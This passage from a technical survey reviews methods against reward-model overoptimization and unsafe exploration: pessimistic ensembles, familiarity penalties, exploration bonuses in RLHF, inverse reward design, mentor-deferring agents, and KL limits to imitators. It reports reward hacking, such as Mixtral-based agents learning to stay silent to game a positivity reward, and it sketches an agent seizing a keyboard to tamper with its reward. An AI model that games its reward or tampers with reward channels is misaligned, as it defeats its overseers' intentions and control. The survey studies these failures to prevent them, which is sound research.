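−β log(average of exp(−r/β))

The average is over that distribution or over the members of an ensemble. The formula comes from imagining an opponent who can change the distribution to make the reward look worse, but who incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original. It approaches the plain average as β grows, because the opponent can change less, and the lowest score as β shrinks toward zero. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with a weight of 1/(2β).

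The table applies the rules to an ensemble of four reward models.

| Rule | Familiar response, scores 4, 4, 4, 4 | Disputed response, scores 6, 6, 6, 2 | Response all four overrate, scores 6, 6, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Lowest | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Average minus half the variance | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Effective reward, β = 1 | 4 | 3.33 | 6 |
| Effective reward, β = 0.1 | 4 | 2.14 | 6 |

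Every rule except the plain average ranks the familiar response above the disputed one. None of them corrects the last response's score, because the four models agree on it. Reward models are likely to share errors, such as overrating length, when they start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons. In Dai and colleagues' tests, two pessimistic ensemble rules with four reward models still led to overoptimization.

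Hahami and colleagues recommend the version for normal distributions as the default for small ensembles, because little beyond a distribution's mean and variance can be estimated from a handful of scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members. They also warn that this version can be far too pessimistic when β is small. For the disputed response, a β of 0.1 gives a score of 5 − 4/0.2 = −15, although no member scored it below 2. The developer could use one β for the KL penalty and another for the opponent, but the weight on uncertainty would then be a free choice again.

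The same mathematics can also reward uncertainty. If the developer averages over the uncertainty in a Bayesian way instead of imagining an opponent, the signs flip and the effective reward for a normal distribution is μ + σ²/(2β). The KL-penalized objective alone doesn't require pessimism, which developers adopt to guard against reward hacking.

### Caution when choosing among many responses

Best-of-n sampling requires no further training, but it also suffers from overoptimization when n is large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each candidate's score. They reverse an exploration method that gives an agent a bonus wherever a network predicts badly.

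The method works in three steps:

1. A language model writes ordinary responses to a set of prompts.
2. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features for these responses.
3. For each new candidate, the squared error of the predictor measures unfamiliarity, and a multiple of that error comes off the candidate's score.

The predictor needs no human judgments. Yu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained it on responses to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, then used it on other GSM8K problems, harder math problems and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 responses per problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

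| Basis for choosing | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination beat either part alone. On the two harder sets, picking the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model worked best. The BigBench-Hard result mainly shows how badly this reward model failed there, since using its scores at all made the choice worse.

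Some of the gain may come from format. In one example, the reward model ranked first among 1,000 responses a long, wrong answer that did not put the final number after a special mark, as instructed. The penalty moved it to 996th place. In another example, a short, correct answer in the requested format rose from 976th to first. The predictor had learned from typical responses, so an odd format counted as unfamiliar whether or not the reasoning was sound.

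When the predictor learned to reproduce the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 responses never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0%. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but gave worse results, probably because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well. Diaz-Bone and colleagues had the same difficulty with exploration bonuses, where a network that generalizes too well can no longer distinguish what is novel.

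Yu and colleagues contrast their penalty with an earlier method that limits the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n sampling. That method also prevents the decline at large n, but for most combinations of models it did not clearly outperform ordinary best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n. Unlike a limit on the whole distribution, a penalty on each response can spare an unusual response that is still familiar to the predictor.

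### A finding that conservative training can backfire

*Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), reports that, contrary to what one would expect, a model that stays close to familiar responses during offline training is a less safe starting point for later training on a learned reward.

The researchers used DPO on general chat comparisons to train three copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They set β to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, so the third copy had the strongest pull toward the reference policy. Each copy then trained online on GSM8K problems, writing new answers that three small reward models scored. The researchers separately tracked the true share of correct answers.

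They divided the learned reward and the true accuracy by their starting sizes, then subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward. A positive gap means the learned reward has outgrown the accuracy. Their measure of damage is the sum of the positive gaps over the whole run, which was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 in order of increasing β. They also report that the most conservative copy was the first to show reward hacking, but not how many steps it took.

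The proposed explanation is that a high β concentrates the model on a narrow range of responses, the reward models disagree more about those responses, and training exploits the disagreement. The average disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09.

The other measurements give this account little support. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, was almost the same for all three copies, at 0.81 to 0.82. The most conservative copy's responses were also slightly *closer* to the reward models' training data. The paper claims that entropy falls as β rises, but the derivation in its appendix gives the opposite sign.

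The measure of damage is also doubtful. It ignores negative values of the gap, but the gap was negative for most of training, so the learned reward mostly lagged behind the accuracy. In the least conservative run, the gap fell as low as minus three million, which suggests that the researchers divided by a starting reward close to zero.

The three runs also differed in how they trained online, as well as in where they started, because the penalty in the online phase grew with β. With one run for each of three settings, the results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues fit a curve to the three points and recommend keeping β below about 1.08. But a curve with three free parameters can pass through any three such points, and they acknowledge that the fit is not strong evidence.

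The paper therefore gives a reason to test conservative starting points before relying on them, but no good reason to prefer a low β. The general worry is still sound, because Nakamoto and colleagues found that a pessimistic robot agent could get worse when it began to learn online, as its values had been pushed too low. This mechanism differs from the paper's, and they observed it much more directly.

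### Bonuses for unfamiliar responses

In *online* preference learning, the language model writes new pairs of responses in each round, a judge compares them, and training continues with the new comparisons. Unfamiliar responses can therefore provide useful information. If the best response has a very low probability, a model that relies on random sampling may never write it for the judge to compare.

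Several teams added bonuses to encourage such responses. Their idea was to favor, among the reward functions that fit the comparisons, those that promise the most. In each round, training would fit the reward model to the data while also trying to increase

max over π of (average reward of π − β KL(π ‖ π₀))

Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this bonus has no effect on the resulting policies. The reason follows from the derivation at the start of this section, where the maximum equals β log Z. Any policy π is the best one for the rewards β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + c, for any constant c, and for these rewards β log Z equals c. The bonus therefore depends only on c, which comparisons don't determine and which doesn't affect what the model writes.

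In one example, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5% and scores of 1, −1 and 0, β is 1, and C appears in no comparison. Raising only C's score by 5 increases the bonus by 2.7. Raising all three scores by 5 increases the bonus by 5 and changes nothing else, and training can always increase the bonus this way.

Li and colleagues prove that if the designer replaces the KL penalty with certain other divergences, the same kind of bonus pulls the policy toward the reference policy, which is the wrong direction. They also grant that earlier methods often worked in practice, because those methods used approximations that changed the bonus.

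Li and colleagues define a bonus as optimistic if it pushes a response's probability up more strongly the rarer that response has been so far. They use the reference policy as a stand-in for what the model has written so far. To satisfy the definition, they put a term that depends on the reference policy into the reward, which offsets the pull of the penalty. In the simplest version for the KL penalty, the bonus is

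− (average of π(y) over responses y drawn from π₀)

Under this bonus, a policy is not penalized for moving probability away from a response, and the reward for doing so is larger when the reference policy gives that response more often. Moving probability from a response with a reference probability of 50% to one with 1% gains 0.49 per unit of probability moved. In practice, the researchers apply the bonus only to rejected responses, so that the chosen ones don't lose probability. The bonus then lowers the probability of the rejected responses without singling out any untried response, and the network's weights determine which other responses gain probability.

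They tested three versions over three rounds of training, with a reward model as the judge. The table gives results with the KL penalty. The first two columns show how often a trained model's responses beat those of its starting model, and the third shows a Llama model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Mistral, win rate | Llama, win rate | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 |
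|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% | 25.7 |
| Best of three earlier bonuses | 79.7% | 74.2% | |
| New bonus, three versions | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% | 24.9 to 28.3 |

These gains are small, and one of the versions did worse than plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The variety of the wording hardly changed. The bonus helped much more on hard math problems, as one would expect, since the starting model seldom wrote the right answers to them. Li and colleagues removed the problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two tries, trained on the remaining 12,000, and measured the share of new problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the share rose from 57.8% without a bonus to between 64.6% and 65.8% with one. On the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it rose from 23.2% to between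 28.2% and 29.5%.

A low reference probability is only a rough sign that the judge hasn't seen anything similar. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compute the bonus from the comparisons themselves. They describe each pair of responses by a list of numbers ψ, the difference between the two responses' internal representations in a frozen language model. The bonus is

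γ √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), with V = λI + the sum of ψψᵀ over all past comparisons

where γ sets its size and λ is a small constant. If every comparison fell into one of several separate categories, with a single number in the list for each, the bonus for a category with n past comparisons would be γ/√(λ + n). With γ and λ at 1, that is 1 for a new category and 0.1 after 99 comparisons. The formula extends the counts of earlier exploration methods to responses that never repeat exactly, because a comparison also reduces the bonus for similar pairs.

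Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, prove that with such a bonus, regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds for a wide range of penalties, including KL and its combination with chi-squared. Going from 1,000 rounds to 100,000 raises the limit on total regret by about two-thirds. Regret here means the shortfall from the best policy *after* subtracting the penalty, so missing an excellent response that the penalty rules out doesn't count as a loss. Because the bonus requires a difficult optimization in every round, Wu and colleagues propose a second method that avoids that optimization.

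### When a new rating can correct the bonus

The proof by Wu and colleagues assumes a new comparison in every round. If the bonus leads the model to write a bad response, the judge rejects it, the estimate falls and the bonus shrinks.

Much of what people call online training lacks this correction. The language model writes new responses, but a fixed reward model scores them, as in the online phase of *Pessimism's Paradox*, so the scores add no information about what people prefer. A bonus that depends on how often the model has written a response would fade without anyone having checked the response. If the bonus depended on recorded comparisons instead, it would never fade, because this training records no new ones. The agent of Parisi and colleagues that kept returning to a coin whose reward it couldn't see was in much the same position.

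| Setting | New information about an unfamiliar response |
|---|---|
| People compare new responses in each round | Yes, though individual judgments are noisy |
| A program checks the answer, as in mathematics | Yes, about whatever the program checks |
| Another model compares new responses | Only as far as that model judges them correctly |
| A fixed reward model scores new responses | No |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No |
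| Best-of-n sampling when a user asks a question | No, unless someone rates the chosen answer later |

In the last three settings an overrated response stays overrated, so a penalty is usually the safer choice. Using a model as judge is harder to classify. In Li and colleagues' chat experiments, the judge was a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The bonus pushed the language model toward responses it had seldom written, and some of these may also have been unfamiliar to the judge. For those responses, the judge's score was new to the language model but could be as much an extrapolation as the score it replaced.

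## Acting cautiously where there is no precedent

A new rating corrects an overrated option only if the learner can still use that rating. If corridor C ends in a deep shaft, an optimistic agent that tries it falls in and cannot use what it learned. Proofs about optimistic exploration usually avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can return to every state or that each episode starts afresh. A destroyed robot, the example in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), cannot recover, so it violates that assumption.

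*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Neither optimism nor pessimism helps it choose, because each gives both actions the same value. An agent that learns only by trying actions cannot guarantee itself a high reward.

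### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that *strong asymptotic optimality*, an attractive guarantee, leads an agent into danger. An agent has this property if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, its expected future reward converges with probability 1 to the best available from its current position. This standard is modest because even a trapped agent can meet it by doing as well as possible within the trap.

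Scale values so that 1 means the maximum reward on every step from now on. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
2. The real environment contains no heaven, so from some point on the agent's value stays below 1 by some margin.
3. A recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a certain course of action would cause event E with a probability of at least ε.

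It follows that E happens with probability 1. Suppose the agent took that course of action only five times, ever. Imagine a second environment identical to the real one except that a sixth attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes a sixth attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second one, however, it passes up a value of 1 every time the situation recurs, and the value it gets stays below 1 by a margin. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the first premise.

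The same reasoning rules out any other finite number of attempts, and induction extends it to courses of action that take several steps. The agent must therefore make infinitely many attempts, and the chance that E has not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500.

If the third premise fails, E has become inaccessible, meaning the agent no longer gets recognizable opportunities to cause it. Every event, including the agent's own destruction, therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if it can no longer cause its own destruction, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities to reach that point.

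The argument depends mostly on the first premise. A designer who can rule out hidden heavens, perhaps because the environment has a few well-understood states, doesn't need an agent that performs well in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues chose this wide class because an advanced agent in the real world could not rule much out in advance. The second premise would fail if the operators gave the agent the maximum reward forever, and the agent could then stop exploring. But the three asymptotically optimal agents that the paper reviews would still try everything.

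The conclusion is also weaker than the title suggests. It holds for a chess program, which cannot destroy itself but which nobody would call incapacitated, and for an agent behind a guardrail sturdy enough to make destruction impossible. The theorem also sets no time limit, so the destruction could come long after it matters to the designer.

An agent can escape the theorem by giving up on asymptotic optimality, but it may then miss out on something good that it never tries. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, which he never tested.

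A *Bayesian* agent, which weighs its hypotheses by probability and maximizes expected reward, can make the same choice. In the paper's example, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent sticks with action 0 for good, even though action 1 might turn out to be better.

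### Treating the written reward as evidence

A written reward function assigns a value to every state, including those its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that the agent treat this function as evidence about the intended reward, and only for the situations the designer had in mind.

In the Lavaland example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps contain dirt, grass and targets. The test maps also contain lava, which the designer forgot to penalize, so a robot that follows the written reward exactly may drive straight through the lava.

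The reward of a route is w · φ, where φ counts the features along the route, such as cells of each terrain, and w gives each feature a weight. The method assumes that a designer with true weights w chooses the written weights w̃ with a probability proportional to

exp(b × the average of w · φ over the routes that w̃ produces in training)

where b measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to infer w from w̃. No training route contains lava, so the lava count is zero and the true weight of lava has no effect on this probability. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the written reward, even if the designer wrote a weight of 0 for it.

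Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward, a detour around one lava cell subtracts 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to three possible weights for lava.

| Route | Lava worth −5 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Detour | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

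A robot that maximizes average reward over the possible weights crosses the lava, as does one that uses the written weight of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning, in which the robot samples possible weights and chooses the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample. Here, that route is the detour.

Comparing actions by their worst cases requires a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. Suppose a robot picks the action with the better worst case, and action A is 4 better than B under one candidate reward and 1 worse under another. If B is set to 0 under both rewards, A's worst case is −1 and the robot picks B. If A is set to 0 instead, B's worst case is −4 and the robot picks A. The robot's choice depends on where the zero is arbitrarily set, even though the evidence is the same.

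The researchers tried three reference points. Giving the starting state a value of 0 makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. Using the average features of the training routes makes it fall back on similar routes. The third compares each route with all the other possible ones. The training average worked best in a preliminary test, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

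Taking the worst case separately at each step was also safer than taking it once for the whole route. In a limited sample, there may be no single set of weights that gives every dangerous terrain a low value, but the stepwise method only needs at least one set for each terrain, and it can be a different set each time.

In the main experiment, 5% of the cells in the test maps were lava, and the researchers measured how often each robot entered one. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took their reward function literally, and they avoided it reliably when each terrain had its own indicator. They also coped when two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed in the test, where one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The robots went to a target that both sensors recognized.

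In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements per cell and no lava indicator. When the written reward was a linear function of those measurements, the results were nearly as good as in the simple version. When a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target.

The method assumes that the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the features. That assumption would probably fail if the robot saw terrain only as color values. A risk-averse robot also avoids good surprises. If the unknown cell held gold worth 5, the robot would miss 6 by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer about such cases, which would replace the default with a rating.

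### Planning for the worst plausible world

The robot in Lavaland can predict where each move leads and is uncertain only about the value of each place. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) extends this caution to an agent that is unsure how the world works. The agent assigns probabilities to a set of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold f, then follows the plan with the best worst case across those models.

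| World model | Probability | Value of a familiar plan | Value of a new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.5 | 0 |

With f at 85%, the agent considers the first two models and picks the new plan, whose worst case is 0.8. With f at 95%, it also considers the third model and picks the familiar plan.

An agent this cautious explores little, so it has a *mentor*, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action on its behalf. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and uses them to compute the reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the random amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 and the mentor's reward is 0.4 higher, the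 agent has a 20% chance of deferring. The agent also defers whenever the highest worst-case value it can achieve is zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

The other concerns safety. Take any event E that has never happened and that a program could recognize within certain limits of time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, is at least

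1 − (1 − f)/(c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true world. The constant c compares w with the agent's initial probability for a *doomed copy*, a world identical to the true one except that all rewards are zero once E happens.

Until E happens, the true world and its doomed copy make the same predictions, so no evidence can make the copy less probable relative to the true world. If f is high enough, the copy always stays among the models the agent considers, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. This argument uses an imagined world that turns into hell the first time E happens, whereas the proof that an agent must try everything uses one that turns into heaven after one more attempt than the agent ever makes. Nobody has to describe the disaster in advance, because the set of models already includes a doomed copy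 for every event of this kind.

The required caution can be extreme. If w is 0.1% and c is 1%, keeping the risk below 1% requires an f of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent becomes more confident in the true model. If that raised w to 50%, an f of 99.995% would be enough.

They also argue informally that pessimism would discourage an agent from tampering with its rewards. An agent might have two models that fit its experience, one in which reward depends on how satisfied its operators are and another in which it depends on what someone types at a certain keyboard. Seizing the keyboard would earn high reward under the second model but low reward under the first, and a pessimistic agent would judge the action by the lower value.

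### Objections to worst-case planning

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody can run this agent except with a very simple set of models. They answer that better approximations to Bayesian reasoning in general would also help here. But the safety proof depends on the doomed copies, and an approximation might drop them because they are improbable and make no distinctive predictions.

The set of models must also include the true model of the world. Cohen and Hutter can include every world that a program could simulate, which makes this a mild assumption, but the computation is then infeasible. A set small enough to compute with may well leave out the true model.

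The agent might also be too timid to be useful. The safety guarantee applies to every unprecedented event in the chosen class, so an agent with a high f tends to avoid new cures as well as new disasters. Cohen and Hutter reply with a case where the agent provably beats its mentor at any f below 100%. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time. This shows that it doesn't merely imitate, but the mentor often takes both actions. For harder tasks, they argue that people often fail to use patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could use them.

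The proof that deferring fades away does not show how quickly it fades, so the agent could depend on its mentor for a very long time. Worst-case planning also sacrifices reward when the world turns out to be safe. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares ordinary Bayesian agents with one that does not assign probabilities to its world being safe or risky and plans for the worse of the two. In a relatively safe setting, the worst-case agent lost substantially more reward than the others.

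### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that an action the mentor takes in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, and that the risk grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations. This lets an agent use a mentor without weighing every possible world.

Similarity between situations isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. A proof shows that if an agent asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps, there are problems where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many small regions that the agent never asks about most of them. The right action in each region is independent of the rest, so the agent has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess carries only a small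 risk, but the risks accumulate. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one through 50,000 wrong guesses is 0.7%.

The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn where mistakes are harmless. The agent then combines two rules:

- It usually follows a policy from the class, favoring those that have matched the mentor's answers so far.
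- It asks the mentor if the current situation is too far from every situation where the mentor is known to have taken the proposed action.

The first rule keeps wrong actions rare, and the second keeps each one from being very dangerous. As the number of steps grows, the agent's extra chance of catastrophe over the mentor's goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks the mentor.

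The number of questions can still be very large when situations have many features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions for T steps and n features. Over a million steps, that is 100,000 questions for one feature and about 720,000 for ten.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible actions. The agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward and its rate of asking for help both go to zero, even with infinitely many states. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent can ask the mentor which action to take, provided the mentor knows.

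### Why an imitator may permit what its teacher never would

Developers of language models often limit how far training can move a model from a reference policy that imitates human text. A limit on the KL divergence from people themselves would rule out anything those people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a limit on the divergence from an *imitator* is much weaker.

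Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01, so the imitator is close to them. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

A careful imitator has to leave some probability on such actions, because past human behavior doesn't determine what people would do in a new situation. The theorem applies to an ideal Bayesian imitator whose models are computer programs, with shorter programs starting at higher probability. For every program that predicts human behavior, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts that people will pursue maximum reward. If the addition takes Δ bits of code, the altered program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability of the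 original. Both programs fit the human data from before the event equally well, so that data cannot lower the ratio.

After the event, an agent can switch to the reward-maximizing behavior while adding at most about Δ bits of divergence over its whole lifetime. For example, 20 bits would correspond to a probability of about one in a million and a divergence of 13.9 in the natural-logarithm units used earlier. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent would lose 1.4 units of reward once and could then collect the higher reward indefinitely.

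The length of the addition depends mainly on how simply a program can describe the reward and the event. As human data grows, the simplest event still without precedent becomes more complex, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

Researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher, and the unmodified model played the student. A separate network scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 per 256-token conversation.

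The agents learned to say nothing. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent once both sides had stopped talking added little more. With a limit of 20, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the conversation. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching better than that of the agents 85% of the time with a limit of 10 and 89% of the time with a limit of 20.

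A divergence of 10 roughly corresponds to behavior the model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student's remarks with silence. In longer conversations under the same limit on total divergence, the agents fell silent at least as often, even though the average divergence per token was lower. A small divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave acceptably in a long conversation.

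The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behavior that its imitator fails to rule out. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behavior is simple to describe, since silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian imitator. The results come from six trained agents on one artificial task. The researchers discarded a seventh agent that earned much less reward.

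### From "wouldn't" to "mightn't"

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the demonstrator assigns, instead of averaging the models. The table shows this for two equally plausible models of a demonstrator.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Lowest |
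|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the student | 90% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| End the lesson | 10% | 28% | 19% | 10% |
| Say nothing | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

An agent regularized to the average of the plausible models can always say nothing, with a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. If the agent is regularized to an imitator that uses the lowest probability among those models, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit forbids saying nothing. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the lowest probability never exceeds the demonstrator's, so a limit on divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrator.

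The lowest probabilities in the table add up to 80%, so the imitator asks for help with the remaining 20% probability. An earlier theorem shows that if the probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum of these cubes over all time is finite. The expected number of requests in T steps therefore grows no faster than T^(2/3), so a thousand times as many steps bring at most about a hundred times as many requests.

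No one yet knows how to build a good approximation. Several networks could approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. The ensembles of reward models described earlier have the same weakness. The rule would also limit how far an agent could surpass people by doing things no person would do.

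### What people have to provide

| Proposal | What people provide | What the agent does without precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | A written reward, the situations it was meant for, and a prior over possible rewards | Avoids the unknown |
| Worst-case world models | A mentor on call and a prior over worlds | Takes a safer action or defers |
| Asking when unfamiliar | A mentor on call and a class of policies that includes the mentor's | Asks |
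| "Mightn't" imitation | Demonstrations, a prior over demonstrators, and someone to ask | Avoids what the demonstrator might never do, or asks |

Inverse reward design needs the least human time once the robot is running, but the robot can't learn that an unknown terrain is good unless someone answers its questions. The other three methods use a person's knowledge of what to do instead of having the robot find out by trial.

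More ratings can replace a mentor if people judge an action before it takes effect, as in online preference learning. If an action takes effect immediately, a rating given afterward may be too late.

A mentor who acts also provides protection that a supervisor with only a veto does not. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognize the danger if an agent begins it. Someone like this might fail to veto the sequence as a supervisor, but would probably never start it as a mentor choosing the actions. The guarantees are still only as good as the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no one can perform a high-stakes task with almost no risk, it may be better not to give it to an agent.
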